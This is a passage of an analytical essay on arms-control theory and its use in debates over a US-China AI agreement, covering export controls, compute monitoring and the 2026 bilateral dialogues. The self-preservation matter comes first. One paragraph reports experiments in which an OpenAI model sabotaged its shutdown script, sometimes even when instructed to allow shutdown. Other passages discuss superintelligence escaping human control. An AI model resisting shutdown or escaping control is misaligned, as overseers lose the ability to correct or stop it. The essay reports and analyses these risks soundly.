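Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programs by 1996, although it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It still obstructed United Nations inspectors. The United States was trying to get Saddam Hussein overthrown at the time, and the CIA had penetrated the inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with plotters. Saddam's palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them. The Special Security Office was responsible for both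 concealing the weapons programs and running his personal security. Almost all the visits Iraq obstructed involved places like these, and senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons.

Coe and Vaynman conclude that Iraq would have let inspectors go anywhere if their visits had not endangered the regime, and that the 2003 war would then not have happened. This seems too strong, given Iraq's plans and Washington's wish to remove Saddam. The case also supports Gray's argument more than they acknowledge. Inspections were dangerous to Saddam because a hostile government was plotting against him, so it is hard to separate the effect of hostility from that of the trade-off between transparency and security.

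The interwar case is better evidence against Gray, because one of Britain's worries was what inspectors would reveal to France, a friend. Britain had promised in the Locarno treaty of 1925 to defend France against a German attack, but in 1932 the Admiralty warned that some British stocks of war material had "dwindled to a dangerously low level". Ministers feared that inspections would show France how little the promise was worth. The United States had the more conventional worry that Japan would learn too much about the defenses of the Philippines.

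The same governments did limit battleships, which took years to build in open shipyards where spies could watch, but they failed to limit armies and air forces. Factories that made civilian planes could switch to bombers, and conscription gave a country like France a reserve of trained men whom no spy could distinguish from civilians. Coe and Vaynman treat small breaches of the tonnage limits as marginal because large ones would be obvious. The *Bismarck* was almost a fifth heavier than Germany had announced, which suggests that they take such breaches a little too lightly.

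American officials recognized the trade-off early in the Cold War. A 1951 CIA report said that the more thorough the inspection, "the greater would be the risk of sensitive disclosures by the US". A proposal to freeze missile numbers failed in 1964, and SALT I succeeded eight years later, when satellites could do more of the counting. In talks on intermediate-range missiles, the United States first demanded inspections "anytime anywhere", then realized it could not accept Soviet inspectors at its own secret plants. It later proposed access to a single production site, with a sensor that would show whether a missile leaving the factory was of a banned type without revealing the design of the others. That proposal is a real-world counterpart to the 30 percent method.

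But relations between Washington and Moscow also improved between 1964 and 1972, and again between 1983 and 1987, so these comparisons cannot show whether monitoring or politics mattered more. Coe and Vaynman also risk circular reasoning, as Gray's defenders do, because they judge how severe the trade-off was largely from what officials said about it, and officials who want a deal are likely to find inspections tolerable.

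The theory does help in judging individual agreements. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran gave inspectors good access to reactors and centrifuge plants but not to the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives for a bomb. Critics saw this as a loophole, but on Coe and Vaynman's reasoning, Iran might never have signed a deal that covered the bases, because inspectors there could have identified targets for a future American attack. Neutral inspectors would avoid this problem in principle, but both sides would have to believe they were neutral, and Iraq's experience with United Nations inspectors suggests that such trust is hard to establish.

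### Why some weapons are easier to limit

A better test would keep the governments the same and vary the weapon. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) provide material for one in *Dual Use Deception*, which examines 24 military technologies. They consider each technology's distinguishability (how easily an outsider can tell its military uses from its civilian ones) and its integration (how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use it). When military and civilian uses look alike, inspectors have to see more of a site, which raises the 60 percent in the example above. When a technology is widely used, inspectors checking one use learn about many others, which lowers the 40 percent.

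Some technologies changed category over time, so the 24 technologies make 29 cases:

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use easy to identify** | 2 cases, including long-range missiles since 1970. Best prospects for agreement. | 16 cases, including warships and aircraft. Agreements rely on spying or restricted inspections. |
| **Military use hard to identify** | 6 cases, including nuclear and chemical technology. Agreements need narrow scope or intrusive inspections. | 5 cases, including cyber weapons and drones. Almost no agreements. |

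The five cases in the bottom right corner are cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, biotechnology since 1953 and space technology since 1970. The only arms control agreement among them is the 1972 ban on biological weapons, which has no inspection system. Military and civilian uses of nuclear technology are also hard to tell apart, because a plant that enriches uranium for power stations can enrich it for bombs. But nuclear technology has few other uses, so a state can open its nuclear plants to inspectors without revealing much about the rest of its forces.

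Arms control in space became harder as weapons became harder to distinguish from peaceful spacecraft. In the 1960s American intelligence could tell a scientific satellite from an orbiting weapon, and in 1967 the superpowers agreed, without any inspections, to keep nuclear weapons out of orbit. By the late 1970s a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it. Soviet negotiators wanted the American Space Shuttle on the list of banned anti-satellite weapons, and the Americans struggled to find a way to prove that it was harmless. The anti-satellite talks were stalling when the two governments signed the SALT II agreement on missiles in June 1979. Another round of anti-satellite talks failed between 1987 and 1989, while the superpowers were agreeing to destroy their intermediate-range missiles.

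Hostility between the two countries cannot explain why they agreed about one weapon and not another in the same year. Gray might have said that the countries gave up the weapons they valued less. Vaynman and Volpe do not rule this out, since they claim only that technology matters when other things are equal. They also assigned the categories themselves, using historical evidence that leaves room for judgment. On SALT I, for example, they play down the better satellites that figure in the earlier paper and emphasize that the Soviet Union had moved its missiles into silos, where they no longer looked like space rockets on a launch pad. Both changes would have made the missiles easier to count, and the evidence does not show which mattered more.

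### Agreements between states that are unsure of each other

Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* examines when rivals sign arms control agreements. She finds roughly 225 agreements, which makes arms control only somewhat more common than war between states. She counts any written agreement that restrains military forces or behavior, so she includes terms that victors imposed, such as the Treaty of Versailles, as well as the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

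Her argument begins with what each government believes about the other. If a government thinks there is a 10 percent chance that its rival has strong incentives to cheat, an informal understanding is enough, and monitoring would only add costs. At 90 percent, the government is fairly sure that the rival would cheat, so it refuses to sign anything. At 50 percent, it is most uncertain about what the rival would do.

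Agreements become more likely as a government's beliefs about its rival move from either extreme toward the middle. A government that put the chance of cheating at 10 percent and becomes less sure will hedge by putting the informal understanding in writing and adding light monitoring, such as a data exchange. A government that put the chance at 90 percent and becomes less sure may risk a deal because the rival now seems more likely to comply, but only with intrusive monitoring in case it does not. Both governments still hold their old opinion of the rival, but with less confidence.

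Vaynman thinks this doubt often comes from political volatility, meaning domestic changes, such as a new leader or unrest, that make a state's future foreign policy harder to predict. The change does not have to look promising. Menachem Begin in Israel and Atal Bihari Vajpayee in India both led nationalist parties, and each signed an agreement with his country's main enemy within two years of taking office. Begin's 1979 peace treaty with Egypt is one of her examples of risking. Vajpayee's 1999 Lahore Declaration with Pakistan, which included advance notice of missile tests, is her example of hedging during a thaw. The Lahore example is awkward because both countries had tested nuclear weapons the year before and were fighting in the Kargil district of Kashmir within months of the declaration.

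Vaynman also tests the theory statistically on pairs of states, including pairs that reached no agreement. She measures volatility by changes of leader or cabinet, and separately by demonstrations, riots and strikes. She uses votes in the United Nations to estimate how far apart two governments were. A fair test of Gray requires this kind of independent evidence about hostility, although the voting record begins only in 1946 and cannot cover the naval treaties. She uses logistic regression, a standard method for estimating the chance of a yes-or-no outcome, to test whether volatility made an agreement more likely, and related methods to test whether it changed how intrusive the monitoring was.

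Her 2014 Harvard dissertation, an early version of the book, covered agreements from 1816 to 2007. In the abstract, Vaynman reports that both kinds of volatility made an agreement more likely after she controlled for other causes, and that the effect on monitoring depended on the two states' earlier relationship. The abstract doesn't include effect sizes, which matter because agreements are so rare. If, hypothetically, a new leader doubled a hostile pair's chance of an agreement from 1 percent a year to 2 percent, Gray's prediction of no agreement would still be right in 98 years out of 100.

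### Where the theories disagree

Vaynman nearly agrees with Gray about the extreme cases, but they differ about the cases in between. She writes that uncertainty creates opportunities for kinds of cooperation that were "either unnecessary or unacceptable without it", which is close to Gray's "impossible or unimportant".

| Situation | Gray's paradox | Monitoring model | Uncertainty theory |
|---|---|---|---|
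| Friends, sure of each other | Easy but unimportant | No deal needed if neither would arm | Informal restraint |
| Friends, newly unsure | Still unimportant | Deal if monitoring is good and safe enough | Lightly monitored agreement |
| Enemies, sure the other would cheat | Impossible | Deal if monitoring is good and safe enough | No agreement |
| Enemies, newly unsure | Impossible until aims change | Deal if monitoring is good and safe enough | Heavily monitored agreement |

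The monitoring model and the uncertainty theory, both of which Vaynman helped to develop, give different predictions for enemies who are sure of each other's bad intentions. In the model, good monitoring makes trust irrelevant, so two governments that fully expect each other to cheat could still sign an agreement. Under the book's uncertainty theory, they would not. The likely reason is that the model includes almost no drawback to inspections except the secrets they expose, while the book also counts the money and effort they require. A government that is almost certain a deal will fail has little reason to spend either on inspections.

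Gray thought enemies could agree only after their aims had changed, whereas Vaynman thinks they need only suspect that the aims might change. If Gray is right, agreements should follow only changes of leader that brought a friendlier policy, but if Vaynman is right, they should also follow changes that turned out not to affect policy. Her finding that volatility in general makes agreements more likely fits her theory but does not rule out Gray's, because a minority of friendlier new governments could account for the whole effect.

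States can also sign an agreement without being restrained by it. Vaynman's definition of an agreement includes the Treaty of Versailles, which Germany later broke. She also assumes that states can gain from arms control, and says she does not argue for this assumption. Her data can therefore test Gray's claim that enemies cannot agree, but not his claim that their agreements are unimportant. Testing the second claim would require counting the weapons that states gave up because of a treaty.

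## How the argument is used about AI agreements

No treaty yet limits the capability of the AI systems a country may build, so applying Gray's argument to AI means making a prediction. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) make that prediction most directly in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, published in July by the institute Gray co-founded. Michaela Dodge also wrote the recent book-length defense of Gray, and Michael Hochberg is a physicist who has founded several semiconductor companies.

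### The case against a treaty with China

Dodge and Hochberg, like Gray, begin with clashing political aims. They argue that the United States and China want incompatible world orders and that each sees AI as a source of power to achieve its aims. They also expect China to cheat. The rule of law would make American companies obey a treaty, they write, while the Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies did not.

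They argue that inspectors could not catch the cheating, because civilian and military AI are the same technology. One model can write both a legal brief and a phishing campaign, and nothing an inspector could count would change between the two tasks. They therefore want Washington to give up on treaties, develop AI as fast as possible, and deny China and its partners the chips, chipmaking tools, cloud access and expertise they need to keep up.

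Dodge and Hochberg cite *House of Cards* for the claim that meaningful limits between adversaries are "politically impossible", but their account of China differs from Gray's. Gray expected hostile states to refuse any limit that mattered. Dodge and Hochberg write that China has "a strong preference" for arms control on AI, partly because it intends to cheat and partly because it is behind. In their view, the United States could get an agreement but should turn it down. Better verification would ease the worry about cheating, but a cap that both sides obey would still let the side that is behind catch up.

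According to a note at the end of the paper, Claude 4.7, an AI model made by Anthropic, largely wrote the section on the current state of AI, and the authors edited it. The ideas came from a conversation between one author and the model. That section contains the citation of *House of Cards* and most of the argument that nobody can inspect AI. The model's role makes the paper weaker evidence that specialists, thinking independently, find Gray's book a good guide to AI. It does not make the argument wrong, and Dodge already knew Gray's work well.

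Opponents of a treaty can make their case without Gray's argument. R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China*, which the Washington think tank published shortly before the May 2026 summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, never mentions him. R Street favors talking to China about AI and setting up crisis channels, but warns against signing anything. Although it accepts that the two countries may share some concerns, it argues that when cheating is hard to detect and leaving carries little penalty, a treaty restrains only the party that honors it.

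R Street's best example is the 1972 ban on biological weapons, which the Soviet Union signed before secretly building one of the largest biological weapons programs in history. Its other example, the naval treaties, fits less well, because Japan left them openly and better verification would have changed little. R Street also argues that AI has no equivalent of naval tonnage, because the number of parameters in a model (the values adjusted during training) is a poor guide to what it can do. R Street is right about parameters, but the main proposals would count chips or computation instead. Much of R Street's case depends on inspectors being unable to catch cheating reliably, but Gray's does not.

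### Controls instead of agreement

Export controls appeal to people who agree with Gray because one state can impose them without its rival's consent. The United States tightened its controls on November 19, 2026, when a rule took effect requiring licenses for advanced chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule targets data centers outside China where Chinese companies can rent chips, a practice described in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

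Export controls share some of the problems of treaties. Dodge and Hochberg describe how Singapore charged three men with fraud in 2025 over servers containing restricted chips, and how Reuters found at least eleven Chinese entities seeking access to such chips through cloud services. They take these cases as a sign that nobody could enforce an AI treaty, and then recommend stricter export controls, which depend on tracking the same chips. The two do differ, because a government can enforce controls at factories and ports in friendly countries, while a treaty would need some access inside China. But if governments can track chips well enough to keep them out of China, they have already done part of the counting that a treaty would require.

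Controls also weaken over time. Dodge and Hochberg cite estimates that the West's hold on these technologies has a half-life of five to ten years. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that China was ordering few of the second-tier Nvidia chips it was still allowed to buy because it was trying to build its own. He thought China's chipmakers were "probably many years behind", but if they catch up, Washington will have less to withhold and less to bargain with. A supporter of a treaty could conclude that the United States should negotiate while it is ahead. Dodge and Hochberg would presumably answer that it should use the time to extend its lead.

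### If uncontrolled AI threatens everyone

Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, dispute the premise that rivals with clashing aims have nothing to gain from restraint. They start from the belief behind the race, that superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) would give its owner a decisive military advantage. If so, they argue, a country that expects to lose may attack before its rival finishes. The winner may also lose control of its system, or end up with a few people holding power over everyone else. A government that understood this would prefer mutual restraint to a race, and would race mainly for fear that its rival was racing.

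The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California group that thinks superintelligence would probably cause human extinction, has drafted a treaty on this basis. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher and colleagues, 2025) would have the United States and China lead a coalition that bans the largest training runs and monitors smaller ones. Monitoring would cover any cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips. The two governments could sign it without settling their differences over Taiwan or anything else.

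An invented example shows what this reply needs to be true. The numbers are payoffs to one state, and higher is better.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **State holds back** | 3 | 0 |
| **State races** | 2 | 1 |

If *p* is the chance that the rival holds back, the average payoff is 3*p* for holding back and 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, for racing. Holding back is therefore better whenever *p* is above one half. The two states can remain as hostile as before. Each needs only to be fairly confident that the other is holding back, and monitoring can help with that.

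Now suppose winning would bring lasting dominance at little risk, so racing while the rival holds back is worth 4. The state would then prefer to race whatever it expected the rival to do. A treaty could still work if monitoring caught cheating early enough for the other side to respond, because mutual restraint, at 3, is better than a mutual race, at 1. But if the state is already ahead and expects to win even against a rival that races, a mutual race might be worth 3.5 to it. It would then refuse even a treaty with perfect monitoring.

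Gray's argument is strongest in this last case. Daley, who supports monitoring and does not mention Gray, concedes that a country would have no incentive to take part if it expected its large lead to become permanent. The country behind might still welcome the arrangement. He thinks an agreement is most plausible when neither side can be sure that a temporary lead will last.

Nobody knows how long a lead would last or how likely a loss of control is. On loss of control, Dodge and Hochberg supply evidence for the other side. They describe experiments in which o3, an OpenAI model, sabotaged its shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 even when it was instructed to allow the shutdown. They acknowledge that the scenarios were contrived, but conclude that controlling the spread of such technology is "incredibly important" and treat this as a reason to keep it from China. Yet export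 controls would do nothing about an American system that resisted shutdown, which would endanger Americans first.

The weakness of the shared-danger argument is that leaders have to believe in the danger. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that Trump has described staying ahead of China as his chief concern in AI. Bessent has called American laboratories' lead the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models. Cold War leaders had seen what nuclear weapons did to two cities, but no AI system has yet caused a comparable disaster.

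If the danger is real, though, it also undermines the other half of the paradox, that reachable agreements are unnecessary. A British AI system that escaped control would threaten the United States, even though British missiles do not. The arithmetic in the first part of this reference assumed that the need for an agreement equals hostility, *h*. If the need were 0.8 between any two countries and the chance of agreement were still 1 − *h*, the benefit would be 0.8(1 − *h*), which is largest between close friends. The easiest agreements to reach would then still be useful, although a pact among friends would leave out China.

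### What counting chips can and cannot do

Training the most capable AI models takes a lot of power and cooling and thousands of advanced chips, which only a few companies can make. Dodge and Hochberg therefore go too far when they write that nothing about AI is suited to "inspections or ceilings". A limit on large training runs would also avoid the problem of telling civilian from military AI, because it would apply to both. But the same data centers serve commerce, intelligence agencies and the armed forces, so the transparency-security trade-off applies here too. Daley places data centers somewhere between missile silos, which are easy to see and serve one purpose, and biotechnology, which is hard to see and serves many.

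MIRI's proposal sets its threshold at sixteen H100s, which fit in two standard servers and are far too few for a satellite to spot. Verification at that level would have to rely on tracking chips from the factory onward. A low threshold leaves more margin for error as training methods improve, but it also subjects many more chip owners to inspection, most of whom have no connection to superintelligence.

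Daley examines a more modest agreement, under which the United States and China would declare any training run above an agreed amount of computation before starting it. Laboratories and cloud companies would keep records that are hard to falsify. A joint technical body would compare the records with chip inventories and ask for access when it found discrepancies. Both countries could keep building more capable systems without being taken by surprise.

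Even this would expose secrets. A series of harmless-looking reports might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, where its bottlenecks are, or how quickly a country could mobilize its computing power in a crisis. The inspected side must also consider what its rival could extract from stored data with future AI systems. Better sensors can make a deal possible, as in the missile factory example, but Daley argues that better analysis can also make a country willing to show less, so progress in monitoring could make agreement harder.

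He wants a system that confirms compliance while revealing as little else as possible, and that lets the inspected country check what the system has revealed. Researchers have measured and reduced leaks of other information in six limited tasks, but nobody has shown that this would work against a determined government. There would also be arguments at home over how much doubt to accept, as there were in 1963 over the number of inspections. Daley expects opponents to propose "killer amendments masquerading as engineering requirements". Computation will also become a less reliable warning sign as training grows more efficient and as models gain ability by reasoning for longer when people use them.

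Daley's largest concession is that verification "cannot manufacture a mutual interest in restraint where none exists", and Gray would have agreed. But Daley also points out that technical work can come before political agreement. The Group of Scientific Experts, an international panel that began in 1976, spent two decades testing ways to detect nuclear explosions, working through some of the worst years of the Cold War. Negotiators later built its ideas into the comprehensive test ban. Daley warns that AI is moving too fast for another twenty-year effort.

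### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 that their governments would hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that the first talks took place in September as part of trade negotiations in the United States. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng led them, according to the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn (2026). In May, R Street had objected that the Treasury should not be setting technical norms for AI safety.

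After Xi's visit to Washington later that month, the White House issued the main official text, a fact sheet titled *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), late on September 25. It announced a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. China published a nearly identical text the next day, and Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) confirmed both points. ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two versions together. The next exchange was due by November in the American text and in November in the Chinese one. The American text also called the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, while the Chinese text called it AI, although Berkowitz reports the White House as saying that both sides had agreed to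 use Trump's term. Neither government explained what would count as an incident.

On November 11, Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reported that Bessent said the dialogue had begun. By early December, neither government seemed to have published a list of participants or any results.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, the day the American chip rule took effect. Xi called for coordination on safety, while Trump rejected global regulation (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). The next day Bessent announced that the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. He first said the agreement covered "any military decisions", then that it meant no major operation should begin without a human involved, which is a much weaker promise. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued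 efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the Chinese account, reports that Xi wants AI to stay under human control but mentions no agreement about military use. More than a week later, neither side had explained how the understanding would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

All this counts as arms control under Schelling and Halperin's definition, since a channel for incidents might stop an accident from becoming a war. But it is not important if the test is whether a state gave up something it had the money and plans to build. The record to date fits Gray's formula, because the two governments have agreed only on things that required them to give up almost nothing. But other theories would predict the same. Coe and Vaynman would expect no real limits until someone works out how to monitor them safely, and R Street recommended roughly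 this outcome. An agreement that made one country delay a training run it wanted to do would be a much better test.

The two countries are also not the bitter enemies that the absolute version of the paradox describes. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes a hug at the airport and a "fragile rapprochement". At the same meeting, Xi warned Trump about Taiwan, and Trump answered that the United States does not support Taiwanese independence. The two countries look like moderate rivals, and the milder version of the paradox leaves such rivals some room to agree on limits that matter.

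The understandings the United States and China have reached may not last, since none is part of a ratified treaty, which Bunn found more durable. Trump told Xi that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", an assurance that does not extend to their successors.
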